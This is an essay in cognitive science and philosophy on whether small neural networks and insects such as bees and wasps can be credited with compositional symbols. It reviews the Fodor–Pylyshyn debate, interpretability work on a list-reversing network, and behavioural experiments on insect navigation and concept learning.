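# Whether small neural networks and insects can be credited with compositional symbols

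## What it means to credit a simple system with compositional symbols

Cognitive scientists have traditionally modelled thinking as work on symbols, which are discrete inner items that combine by rule into larger structures, much as words do. Artificial neural networks compute with long lists of numbers instead, and brains with the activity of many cells at once, so neither looks much like a symbol system. Yet some researchers have credited combinable symbols to very simple systems, including bees, flies and networks with only a few thousand adjustable numbers. Others find a rough approximation to symbols in such systems, or nothing of the kind. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the claim means. A small artificial example is a good place to start on the question of meaning.

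### A network that reverses a list

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a threshold or similar function. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The networks learned from 50,000 lists of one to six letters, each paired with the correct answer, without anyone programming in a rule for reversal.

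One of the designs McCoy and colleagues tested is a recurrent network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU). It takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a hidden state, the list of numbers it holds internally, from step to step. After the last letter, a second network, the decoder, has to produce the answer from the hidden state alone. A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, does not have this constraint because it can use all earlier items at each step through a mechanism called attention. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the recurrent network, and all ten scored 100% on lists that had not come up in training.

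To make that possible, the hidden state has to carry both which letters came in and where they stood. If each letter had its own list of numbers, or vector, and the hidden state were simply the sum of the three, Q M Z and Z M Q would produce the same hidden state, because addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" would likewise come out the same as "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each item to its position the binding problem. One solution, the tensor product representation, multiplies every number in an item's vector by every number in a vector for its position, then adds the results across items. McCoy and colleagues found that vectors built this way, after some stretching and rotating, can replace the network's own hidden states with almost no loss of accuracy. Whether the hidden state therefore contains the symbol Q in first place is a further question,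 which inspecting the numbers does not answer.

A network this small is worth studying because researchers can examine it almost completely. They can run all 17,576 three-letter lists through it, record every hidden state, and change any number to see the effect. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, which accepts a practically endless variety of inputs and produces a separate vector at each of many layers for every word or piece of a word. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, those vectors ranged from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers each.

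### Symbols, parts and positions

A symbol is a discrete internal item that stands for something and keeps its identity wherever the system uses it. If the reversing network has a symbol for Q, it uses the same item whether Q comes first or last in the list. A representation is compositional when its parts and the way they combine determine its content. A constituent is a part of a complex representation that is present whenever the whole is. A role is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence or the third letter of a list, and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as "cats" or Q.

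Systematicity and productivity are properties of a system's abilities. A system is systematic if, whenever it can represent "a R b" (the cat chases the dog), it can also represent "b R a" (the dog chases the cat). It is productive if it can in principle represent indefinitely many things with finite means. A language of thought is an inner system of combinable symbols with some or all of the structure of a language.

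Two systems can have the same abilities but work differently inside. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand every sentence, so no test limited to that language will tell them apart. Evans thought one could still distinguish them by examining their internal states, or by introducing a new name in a single sentence, Fz, and seeing whether they go on to understand Gz and Hz. Russin and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers now run tests very like the one with the new name.

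### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The debate took its present shape in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They contrasted it with what they called Classical models, which have two defining features. First, complex representations have constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the content of the constituents and their arrangement. Second, the model's processes respond to that arrangement. For example, an operation might take anything of the form "P and Q" and yield P, whatever P and Q are.

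Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and its inscription of "A and B" literally contains an inscription of "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" which, when active, excites another node labelled "A". Although the label "A and B" has parts, the node does not, and relabelling the nodes would not change what the machine does. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, spreading a node's activity over many units would not help, because this gives the representation physical parts, whereas constituents are parts with content of their own.

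The argument starts from the premise that thought is systematic. Nobody seems able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might be able to say only the first, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the premise to animals without language. They think it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They concede that this is an empirical matter but say they are prepared to bet on it.

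If the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same constituents in different roles, then anyone who can have one can have the other. If the mind instead had a single feature with no parts for John-who-loves and another for John-who-is-loved, nothing would connect the two features, and we couldn't explain why a mind that has one always has the other.

Networks whose nodes have no constituents face this difficulty. An engineer can build a network with a node for only one of the thoughts as easily as one with nodes for both. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a connectionist can't just stipulate that all real brains are systematic. They argue that some mechanism must make brains systematic, and that Classical structure is the only one known to do so.

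That leaves the possibility that some network does have constituents and does process them by their form. In that case, they hold, it is a Classical system that happens to be made of neurons, and connectionism describes the hardware and leaves the theory of thought where it was. Russin and colleagues call this the "mere implementation" objection, and they present the whole argument as a dilemma: network models either fail to match human abilities or match them by being symbol systems underneath. (Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from productivity, but they rest less on it, since a connectionist can simply deny that finite creatures have unbounded abilities.)

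Two of the many replies matter a good deal for small systems. David Chalmers, as Russin and colleagues report, objected that the case against networks relies on features that all networks share, including networks wired up as Classical machines. If the case worked, those machines would be unsystematic too, which is absurd. Robert Hadley observed that one could program a Classical machine to be unsystematic, so having constituents does not guarantee systematicity. Both objections seem right, and together they imply that we have to examine a particular system to find out whether it has constituents, because knowing that it is a network is not enough.

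### Smolensky's reply: symbols as an approximation

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists rejected the challenge, arguing that the supposed regularities are not real, while others, including Paul Smolensky, tried to explain them with models that were meant to be non-Classical. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task, and that symbols belong to a coarser description that is only approximately true of the network. He compared the relation between the two levels to that between quantum and classical mechanics.

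A symbol's content may therefore shift a little with its context. In Smolensky's example, "coffee" contributes something different to "can with coffee" than to "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this was fatal, and they had a good counterexample. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means exactly the same thing each time, not just something similar.

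Smolensky's side may not need the guarantee. A system with approximate symbols should usually draw the right conclusion but occasionally go wrong, perhaps more often in unusual contexts, whereas a system with exact symbols should go wrong only for some other reason, such as running out of memory. The two views therefore predict different patterns of error, and researchers can collect and examine the errors that a small network makes.

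### Six marks of a language of thought

Early defenders of the language of thought often treated it as more or less the same thing as having structured representations. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, ask for more. They list six properties:

1. Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch carries both the colour and the shape.
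2. Role-filler independence. "John" is the same item whether John loves or Mary loves him, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
3. Predicate–argument structure. The system applies a predicate to an argument and gets something that can be true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
4. Logical operators, such as NOT, AND, OR and IF, as separate items that combine with others.
5. Inferential promiscuity. The representations feed into inference automatically, without help from natural language.
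6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general and carry no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not require a system to have all six properties. They expect the properties to cluster, so that finding some makes the others more likely, and they hold that a system may be more or less language-like on each one. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, also allow that a system may have some of the properties and lack others. On that basis, they count arthropods among the animals for which there is evidence of a language of thought.

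Compositionality by itself is not on the list. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that a language of thought must be compositional, but they follow the philosopher Elisabeth Camp in noting that maps are compositional too. The content of a map depends on which markers are on it and where they are placed. Yet a map falls short of a language in at least two ways. Moving a tree marker changes the tree's spatial relation to everything else on the map, so the marker's content depends partly on its position. A map is also accurate or inaccurate as a whole, and usually no part of it applies a predicate to a subject the way "Mary is tall" does. This matters for insects because they navigate. An insect brain that combined a distance with a direction would hold a compositional representation, but it would not follow that the insect had anything like a language.

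Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that networks which bind items through tensor products can only simulate compositionality, because the original items do not keep their identity in the product. If they are right, even a perfect match between a tensor-product formula and the reversing network's hidden states would not mean that the network has a language of thought.

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), the psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that people meet the standard either. He cites a nonverbal task in which participants had to sort scenes by who was acting on whom. About 40% never found the principle. Those who did applied it more readily to typical agents than to untypical ones, which is odd if the role of agent is independent of its filler. Children under about five also have great trouble with categories based on even simple logical rules. Lupyan suggests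 that human compositionality may be simulated too. These findings concern how people learn categories, and a defender of the language of thought could say that people have the symbols but poor access to them. Still, the findings are a reason not to hold small networks to a stricter standard than people. If a small network handles roles and fillers well but unevenly, the unevenness does not yet distinguish it from a person.

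### Four claims about one network

Saying that the reversing network "has symbols" could mean any of four things. The behavioural claim is that the system's behaviour fits a rule stated over symbols. The encoding claim is that researchers can recover the symbolic structure from the system's internal states. The causal claim is that the system's behaviour depends on each part of that structure. The classical claim is that the system holds discrete constituents and processes them by their form alone. These claims run from weakest to strongest, and evidence for one often does not show whether the next is true.

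A device could reverse three-letter lists perfectly by giving each of the 17,576 possible lists an arbitrary serial number, say 4,071 for Q M Z and 12,950 for Q M U, and looking up the answer in a table. The behavioural claim would be true of this device, but the encoding claim would be false, because nothing in the two serial numbers reflects that the lists share their first two letters. The trained network cannot be a table of its training examples, because it succeeded on lists that were not in its training set. An animal or network that experimenters have tested only on familiar cases could still be using a lookup table.

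The encoding claim can hold while the causal claim fails. For example, one half of a network's hidden state might store each letter with its position, while the other half stores the same list in a scrambled code, and the decoder might be connected only to the scrambled half. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen variable out of hidden states, would recover the first, second and third letters without error. But changing the third letter in the unscrambled half would not change the output, because the network doesn't use that copy.

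To support the causal claim, researchers have to change a part and watch the behaviour. In the real network, they can take the hidden state for Q M Z, subtract the vector for "Z in third place" and add the vector for "U in third place". If the network relies on the structure, the decoder should produce U M Q. McCoy and colleagues edited their letter networks this way, and nearly all the edits worked.

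Even so, the classical claim may be false. Vectors that are added together do not stay separate, as letters on a tape do. In a toy case from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], which add up to [2.6, 1.5]. No portion of [2.6, 1.5] is the vector for "dogs", and countless other pairs of vectors have the same sum. Whether the two vectors count as parts of the sum depends on how one uses the word "part". McCoy and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Smolensky, say that the whole is literally the sum of the parts. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a constituent has to be physically present whenever the whole is, and an ingredient that only a calculation can recover does not qualify. The classical claim could also fail in a way that depends less on the meaning of "part". Processing by form alone treats every filler alike. If edits worked for common letters and failed for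 rare ones, the network would depend on its symbols, up to a point, without handling them as a Classical machine does.

### Three general positions

McCoy and colleagues sort the long debate into three positions, each of which takes a different view of the four claims. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows cognitive science to drop symbols from its theories. They can grant the behavioural claim, but they regard the symbolic description as a rough summary that may mislead anyone who takes it for the mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the same term for a more radical view, that psychology can do without representations altogether. Implementationalists, led by Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it is one internally, so the right kind of behavioural success implies the classical claim. Limitivists hold that networks approach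 symbol systems in some limit and in practice realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues credit this position to Smolensky and adopt it themselves. On this view, the encoding and causal claims can be very nearly true of a network even when the classical claim is strictly false.

The implementationalist has a fair point against the eliminativist, as *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning (2024)* acknowledges. Networks with several layers can in principle approximate any function, including any that a symbolic theory specifies, so a successful network does not by itself refute such a theory. The paper also complains that people misuse this point to dismiss networks as uninformative about cognition, and the complaint seems justified, at least for small networks. If a small network does implement a symbol system, researchers can hope to find out which symbols and rules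 it uses, and so learn about the theory as well as the hardware.

Limitivism is the hardest of the three to test because any result between total failure and perfection seems compatible with it. McCoy and colleagues say they are agnostic about which limit is relevant, and their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size, unlimited numerical precision and the disappearance of noise. The view would be more informative if its defenders chose one of these and predicted that symbols sharpen as a network approaches it. This would be easy to test on a network that reverses lists, by training it for longer or making it larger and measuring whether the edits fail less often.

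## Behavioural experiments on insects, and small networks that reproduce them

Most arguments for symbols in insects start from behaviour, because researchers can watch a bee choose or fly far more easily than they can record its brain activity while it does so. Behaviour can directly support only the behavioural claim, that what the animal does fits a rule stated over symbols. To go further and claim that the insect has symbols, researchers must argue that symbols explain the behaviour best, and the strength of that argument depends on how poorly simpler explanations account for it. Simpler explanations have seemed weakest for navigation.

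### Distances and directions that enter new computations

A Tunisian desert ant can find its way home by dead reckoning after wandering in search of food. Each time it turns, it combines the direction it has just walked, which it gets from polarised light in the sky, with an estimate of the distance. In coordinates, a leg of length d at an angle θ from north adds d cos θ to a running total for "north" and d sin θ to a running total for "east". Reversing both totals gives the way home. An ant that has gone 30 metres north and 40 metres east has to walk 50 metres to the south-west, along a line it may never have walked before, in which case past rewards for walking that line can't explain the choice.

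The psychologist Gallistel argues from findings like this that species whose last common ancestor with humans lived in the Cambrian era store multiple symbols in memory to encode relations among the things the symbols refer to, and that these species routinely use complex inferences from these structures to guide their behaviour. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, adds that associative mechanisms could do dead reckoning only if they were organised into what amounts to symbol processing.

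Dead reckoning alone does not seem to be enough evidence that insects have compositional symbols. The two running totals it uses represent something and keep their meaning from one leg of a journey to the next, but they need not be discrete, since two tanks of water that fill and drain could hold them. Better evidence is that insects use the same stored distance and direction for several purposes.

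Honeybees are the main example. A forager that has found food dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface inside the dark hive. The angle of the middle run from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles in that run gives the distance. At midday in the northern hemisphere, when the sun is in the south, a run tilted 30 degrees to the right means that the food is 30 degrees west of south. The forager uses the same distance and direction to get home and to dance, and bees that follow the dance use them to find a place they have never visited.

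Radar tracking has shown that bees also combine what they learn from their own flights with what they learn from dances. *Navigation outside of the box* describes bees that remembered one feeder from their own flights, learned of another from a dance, and took shortcuts between the feeders and the hive. How readily they took them depended on the distance and angle between the feeders. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether recruits learn only a direction and distance to fly from the dance, or also work out where the food is. They caught recruits leaving the hive, released them elsewhere and tracked them. The bees first flew roughly in the direction indicated by the dance, which was wrong from the release site, but their later searching was biased towards the true location of the food.

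Many researchers have discussed such results as evidence about cognitive maps, an idea the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 to explain how rats and other animals navigate (Dhein, 2023). Researchers still dispute whether bees have such maps. *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman et al., 2014) argues that they do, based on experiments that used anaesthesia to stop bees' internal clocks. A bee that wakes with a slow clock misreads the sun, so if it finds its way by recalling a sun-based direction at each familiar landmark, it should go wrong by a predictable angle. However, one direction that the paper attributes to a clock-shifted home vector was also the direction of the feeder the bees had trained on, and at least 8 of 24 bees in one experiment and 7 of 12 in the other first flew that way. They could have been heading for views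 they recognised.

*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, which is sympathetic to a rich account of the dance, concedes that bees might just be adding the vector they learned for themselves to the one they learned from the dance. This is a serious alternative to the idea that bees use a map, but it counts less against Gallistel, because a bee that adds two vectors is still retrieving stored quantities and using them in a new computation. A bee without a map could therefore still have something like symbols. Such computations need not be precise. When recruits come out of an enforced detour, they turn at once towards the place the dance indicated, and their headings as a group centre on the food, but individual bees miss by a wide margin.

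### Carruthers's case for simple minds

Carruthers argues that bees and ants have minds in a demanding sense. On his account, a creature has a mind only if its beliefs are distinct from its desires, and both are discrete, structured states that interact in ways that depend on their structure. It isn't enough that we find it convenient to describe the creature as wanting things.

Carruthers accepts that much insect behaviour needs no beliefs or desires, because it is an innate sequence that perception merely triggers and guides. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket back a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it to the entrance and goes in again, and the experimenter can repeat this indefinitely. *The Emergence of Systematicity in Minimally Cognitive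 Agents* (Calvo, Martin and Symons, 2012) opens with a honeybee that keeps bouncing against a pane of glass. But people sneeze and cough, and nobody takes this to show that they never act on beliefs, so one has to look at insects' flexible behaviour as well.

Carruthers writes out two inferences for bees. In the first, the bee believes that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive and that it is now at the hive. It wants nectar, so it flies 200 metres north. In the second, it has the same belief about where the nectar is, but it believes it is now at the nectar and wants to be at the hive, so it flies 200 metres south. The same belief leads to opposite actions depending on where the bee believes it is and what it wants. Carruthers also gives a general rule that if the bee is at x, F is m metres from x in a certain direction, and the bee wants F, then it moves m metres in that direction. The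 second inference needs an extra step, from "nectar is north of the hive" to "the hive is south of nectar".

The alternative Carruthers considers is a separate module for each kind of behaviour, such as scouting, returning to the hive, deciding whether to dance, and following a dance. He calls this wildly implausible, since at least five modules would have to duplicate the same demanding calculations of distance and direction. He also answers the objection that the bee never represents nectar as being at the place the dance indicates. On this view, a follower learns what the food is by sampling what the dancer carries, not from the dance, and the sample might just switch on a routine for flying where the dance points. Carruthers replies that bees ignore dances even for rich nectar if it is too far away, and that foragers don't dance for it either, so a bee must combine the distance with the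 value of the food before acting.

The reply succeeds against fully separate routines but does less to establish symbols, because Carruthers doesn't discuss a middle option. A bee could hold one pair of numbers for the way from hive to food, use them as they are when hungry for nectar, and reverse their signs when motivated to go home. To decide whether a trip is worthwhile, it could subtract a penalty for distance from a value for sweetness. Such a device shares its calculations between tasks, combines distance with value, and produces both of Carruthers's inferences. Yet it has only two quantities and a switch, and no part of it functions as "nectar" or "hive" does in a sentence. Ruling it out would require showing that bees can put "nectar" and "hive" in other positions.

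### Can bees recombine their concepts?

In the dissertation *Bee-ing There*, Tetzlaff (2006) argues that the systematicity of honeybee navigation favours a Classical theory over a connectionist one. Tetzlaff and Rey (2009) also discuss systematicity in bees in a later chapter, *Systematicity and intentional realism in honeybee navigation*. Bee navigation is certainly systematic to some extent, since a bee that can act on "200 metres north" and on "400 metres east" can presumably act on "200 metres east" too, without learning each combination. But any system that stores distance and direction separately will have that ability, even if it stores them as the pair of numbers in the last paragraph, so this much systematicity does not favour sentences over vectors.

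Gareth Evans's generality constraint is stricter. If a thinker can think that a is F and that b is G, it must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, because these thoughts have the same components. Bees represent where nectar is relative to the hive and where pollen is relative to the hive. Carruthers thinks they might also be able to represent that nectar is 200 metres north of pollen, since a forager that finds its nectar site nearly empty might fly straight to a nearby pollen site. But he doubts that a scout looking for a new home ever represents one nest cavity as 200 metres north of another.

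He argues that if bees have maps, the relation between the cavities is implicit in the map and the bee has no interest in making it explicit, just as people implicitly believe that mountains are harder to eat than rocks without ever thinking about it. If bees have only vectors to and from the hive, their learning mechanisms never produce a belief about that relation, and they cannot infer it. He says the missing thought does not show, in either case, that the thoughts bees do have lack compositional structure.

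The first defence is reasonable, but the second concedes too much. If a creature never has a given thought and cannot be brought to have it, it fails the generality constraint on the most natural reading. If we call that failure a limit on learning or inference, no behavioural test can count against the hypothesis. A simpler explanation of why all the vectors begin or end at the hive is that the format may have no place for a starting point. The hive may instead be built into how the vector works, as sea level is built into an altimeter. On that view, "nectar is 200 metres north of the hive" is our translation, and no part of the bee's state stands for the hive.

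The shortcuts between feeders give Carruthers some support, since a bee that flies directly from one feeder to another is acting on a relation between two places other than the hive. The support is limited because the bee could find the same route by subtracting one hive-based vector from another, without storing any relation between the feeders. A better test would train bees to use a relation between two landmarks, such as food lying a fixed distance from A towards B, then reward them for going from B towards A and see whether they learn the reversed relation faster than a new one. This would test in bees what Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed about squares and triangles.

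### Plants that anticipate the sunrise

Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, offers a different argument against Carruthers: if ants and bees have minds, then by the same reasoning plants do too. His best case is the leaves of certain plants, which follow the sun by day and turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and which keep doing so for up to four days without the sun. Unlike a flower that only reacts to the light in front of it, these leaves seem to have a model of a rhythm in the environment. Carruthers had emphasised that bees can estimate the sun's position from an internal clock, and Calvo Garzón asks why bees should count as having a representation if these leaves do not.

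To argue from this that plants have minds, Calvo Garzón has to loosen Carruthers's conditions, which belong to the Classical picture. He sees no reason to favour that picture over a connectionist one, in which beliefs and desires are spread over the whole system, overlap, and have their effects through statistical properties. He thinks a plant can qualify under the connectionist picture because it has no central processor and works by many local interactions among its cells. His conclusion is conditional, and he leaves the reader to decide whether to accept minds in plants or deny them in insects.

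I don't think the argument refutes Carruthers, since it applies to him only if one drops the condition he cared about most. The leaf uses its stored direction for one purpose. No one has shown that a plant uses the direction of the sunrise to reach different goals on different days, or combines it with a distance, whereas bees do things of this kind. The argument does succeed against a weaker claim, common in discussions of insects, that an animal that anticipates something it cannot currently perceive must be thinking about it. That doesn't follow, because the stored state that anticipation needs can be very unlike a symbol.

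### The lake experiment

One finding seemed to show bees reasoning in a much richer way. James Gould trained two groups of bees to feed on weak sugar solutions at equal distances from the hive, one on a boat in the middle of a lake and the other on the shore. When he made both solutions much stronger, both groups danced on returning to the hive. In Carruthers's retelling of the report, none of the recruits flew out across the lake. As the boat moved closer to the far shore, more and more of them made the trip, so they weren't simply reluctant to cross water.

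The obvious interpretation was that a bee watching the dance works out which place it indicates, finds on a mental map that the place is in the middle of a lake, and does not believe that there is food there. The bee would then be checking what it was told against what it already knew. Carruthers calls this the most striking claim about how bees evaluate information, though he says only that "it has been claimed".

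Wray and colleagues (2008) returned to the question in *Honeybees do not reject dances for "implausible" locations* and found no such rejection. Recruits responded to dances for a feeder on a lake as well as to dances for one on land. As related evidence for maps, Gould had also reported that bees carried in a dark box to a new release point flew directly to their food if they could see a significant landmark. Carruthers notes that other scientists could not replicate this directly.

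Even before the failed confirmation, the result was too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. Recruits can fail to arrive at a feeder for many reasons. They may never have set out, may have turned back over open water, or may have failed to find the boat. Only the first of these involves a judgement made inside the hive, and even that could come from a simple aversion to one direction. The explanation in terms of belief and disbelief was appealing enough to spread well beyond the people who could check it. Carruthers's main argument survives because it rests on how bees weigh distance against value, not on the lake experiment.

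### Sameness, position, number and order

Laboratory experiments offer better control than experiments on a lake. Most laboratory experiments on honeybees use a Y-shaped maze, in which the bee enters and chooses between two arms, only one of which contains sugar solution.

In *The concepts of "sameness" and "difference" in an insect*, Giurfa and colleagues (2001) showed bees a sample at the entrance to a maze and rewarded them for choosing the arm marked with the same stimulus. Bees trained on colours went on to choose the matching pattern when tested with new black-and-white gratings, and bees trained on gratings did the same with colours. Some bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. Others learned the opposite rule, choosing the stimulus that differed from the sample. A bee that had only learned "blue is good after blue" would have no basis for choosing between two gratings, so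 the bees must have learned something that does not depend on the particular stimuli. A simpler proposal than concepts of sameness and difference is that they learned to approach, or avoid, whatever looks familiar.

People can also pass tests of sameness without a separate symbol for "same". Infants can tell a run of two, three or four identical syllables from a run with an odd one at the end, but they fail with five or six. They seem to have a small template for each length. If they had a symbol for "same" that applied to any number of items, the extra syllables should not matter so much.

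In *Simultaneous mastering of two abstract concepts by the miniature brain of bees*, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2012) trained bees on patterns that each contained two different images. For some bees, the correct pattern had one image above the other, and for the rest it had the images side by side. After about thirty trials, the bees applied the spatial rule to unfamiliar images. They also preferred patterns whose two images differed, although nobody had separately trained them to do so. These results don't show that the bees formed a compound concept such as "one above the other and different", because a bee with two independent attractions, one to tall layouts and one to variety, would also be drawn most strongly to a pattern with both features.

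The spatial rule also has a simpler explanation. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) used high-speed video to record bees learning a related task, in which an item had to be above or below a reference item. The bees tended to inspect the lower part of the pattern and could decide from what they found there. A bee that does this only needs to recognise one item in one place. It can ignore the relation between the two items, even though the patterns contain that relation and the experimenter uses it to describe the task.

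Howard and colleagues (2019) made the strongest claim in their paper's title, *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*. Fourteen bees each saw a sample of one to five shapes. If the shapes were blue, the correct arm of the maze had one more shape than the sample, and if they were yellow, it had one fewer. During 100 training trials, the bees received sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for wrong ones. In tests with a sample number not used in training, they chose correctly between 63% and 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

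Calling this arithmetic assumes that the bee represents the sample number, treats the colour as an operator, computes the answer and looks for it. A bee could instead have learned that blue means "choose the fuller display" and yellow means "choose the emptier one", with a general preference for displays that look like the sample. The colour rule is enough to pick the correct answer when one option is above the sample number and the other is below it. When both are on the same side, the preference for similar displays favours the nearer one, which is correct. The colour would still be a learned signal that changes how the bee treats a quantity, but this falls short of adding one. Scores of around two-thirds fit a rough tendency at least as well as an exact operation.

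Tibbetts and colleagues (2019), in *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, tested whether wasps can infer an order. The wasps were trained on five colours, A to E, in neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), and the later colour in each pair came with a mild electric shock. When the wasps then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together, they preferred B. B and D make a good test because each had been safe in one pair and dangerous in another, whereas A was always safe and E never was.

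The wasps may have inferred "B beats D" from "B beats C" and "C beats D", but value transfer could also explain their choice using only associations. B has repeatedly appeared next to A, which is always safe, so it gains some of A's positive value. D has repeatedly appeared next to E, which always brings a shock, so it loses some value. The wasps would then prefer B without representing the order. In an earlier, comparable test, Benard and Giurfa (2004) found that honeybees had no preference for B over D. Tibbetts and colleagues connect the wasps' success with their social lives, since paper wasps live in dominance hierarchies. That may be right, but a species difference in how far value spreads between neighbouring stimuli would produce the same contrast.

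Quilty-Dunn and colleagues base their case for a language of thought in arthropods on other experiments of this type. In one, Loukola and colleagues used a dummy bee to show bumblebees how to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. When the bees later had several balls to choose from, they rolled the one nearest the centre, even if its colour or position differed from that of the demonstration ball. In another, Solvi and colleagues found that bumblebees could recognise by sight objects they had encountered only in the dark. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that bumblebees represent shape separately from colour, place and the sense they are using, and that these representations guide practical inferences. They take this as evidence of two of their six properties, abstract content and inferential promiscuity.

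The transfer from touch to sight is stronger evidence than the rolling of a ball of a new colour, because it requires the bee to have some common code for what it felt and what it sees. A bee that had not stored the first ball's colour would also roll the new one, so rolling it does not show that the bee represents shape and colour as separate parts. Neither experiment tests whether a bee can represent the shape of one object combined with the colour of another.

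### Networks that do the same with less

Critics can easily suggest that a simpler mechanism would explain an insect's behaviour. Several researchers have tested such suggestions by building small networks.

Cope and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, modelled the learning of sameness and difference with known features of the bee's mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures important for learning. Their network works in the following way:

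1. Each stimulus activates its own small set of cells.
2. Cells that have just been active respond less strongly for a while.
3. When the sample appears again in one arm of the maze, it activates the same, now tired, cells, and the total activity is lower than for a new stimulus.
4. A separate pathway receives only this total, with no information about which cells produced it.
5. Reward teaches the network to approach when the total is low, or when it is high if the task is to choose the odd one out.

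Suppose, for illustration, that every stimulus activates 100 cells at strength 1, and that a tired cell responds at 0.6. A match then gives a total of 60 and a mismatch 100. These totals are the same for blue, yellow and a grating, so a rule learned on colours transfers immediately to gratings. Cope and colleagues report that the model fits both how fast bees learn and their final performance, and that it also handles a range of ordinary association tasks.

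The network has a state that tracks sameness across colours, patterns and smells, so in one sense it has abstract content. But the state has no parts. It does not specify which two things are the same, and the network could not use it to represent that A and B match while C and D do not. If bees work like this, they should do worse as the delay after the sample grows, because the cells have more time to recover, and they might treat an unfamiliar but faint stimulus as a match. The faint stimulus is the more useful test, because a bee with a symbol for "same" would also have to remember the sample, and so would also do worse after a longer delay.

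Small networks can also estimate number. Vasas and Chittka (2019), in *Insect-inspired sequential inspection strategy enables an artificial network of four neurons to estimate numerosity*, began with the observation that bees fly close to a display and inspect its items one by one. A network that processes five dots at once has difficulty separating them, since their positions and sizes vary. Flying past the dots separates them in time, because the brightness of the bee's view changes each time it passes from the background to an item. In the network, each of these changes adds to a level of activity that persists between items, and the final level determines the choice. Four units are enough for this, given the right flight path.

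Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a finding that honeybees trained to choose the smaller of two numbers will choose an empty display over one with six items, and they take this to involve an abstract symbol for zero. A network with a running level can make the same choice without such a symbol or extra training. An empty display leaves the level at the bottom, below the level for one item, so "choose the lower" gives the right answer.

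Some number tasks may not even require counting. MaBouDi and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained bees on standard displays, where more shapes usually also means more edges and a busier pattern. They then tested the bees on displays where number conflicted with these continuous features, and found that the bees had learned the continuous features. A network with plausible visual filters and a simple associative rule learned the task from those features alone and reproduced behaviour that other researchers had taken as a sign of numerical ability.

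When a small network reproduces an insect's performance, this shows that the performance doesn't require compositional symbols, but not that the insect lacks them or that its brain works like the network. Cope's model is the most likely to resemble the brain, because its builders constrained it with known anatomy, whereas the four-unit network shows only how few units are needed to count. Modellers also know in advance which results the network has to reproduce, and can keep adjusting it until it does. A match is much more informative when the model predicts an error that nobody has looked for and the bees then make it.

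This line of criticism also has a limit, because one network explains sameness, another explains number, and a third would have to explain rolling balls. If a single bee can do all of these things and also navigate, a defender of symbols can reasonably reply that a common format is a simpler explanation than a long list of separate tricks. This is also Carruthers's argument against separate modules. The argument would be stronger if bees could combine what they learned in different tasks, for example if a bee that had learned "same" and "fewer" separately could follow a rule that used both on its first attempt. The experiments described here mostly test something less demanding, which is whether a learned rule extends to new stimuli, and a network can do that by discarding information.

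### Carey on logical inference

Evidence can be expected to accumulate across tasks only if the six properties of a language of thought tend to occur together, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues assume. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some nonlinguistic systems have some of these properties but denies that there is good evidence for logical operators in animals or prelinguistic infants.

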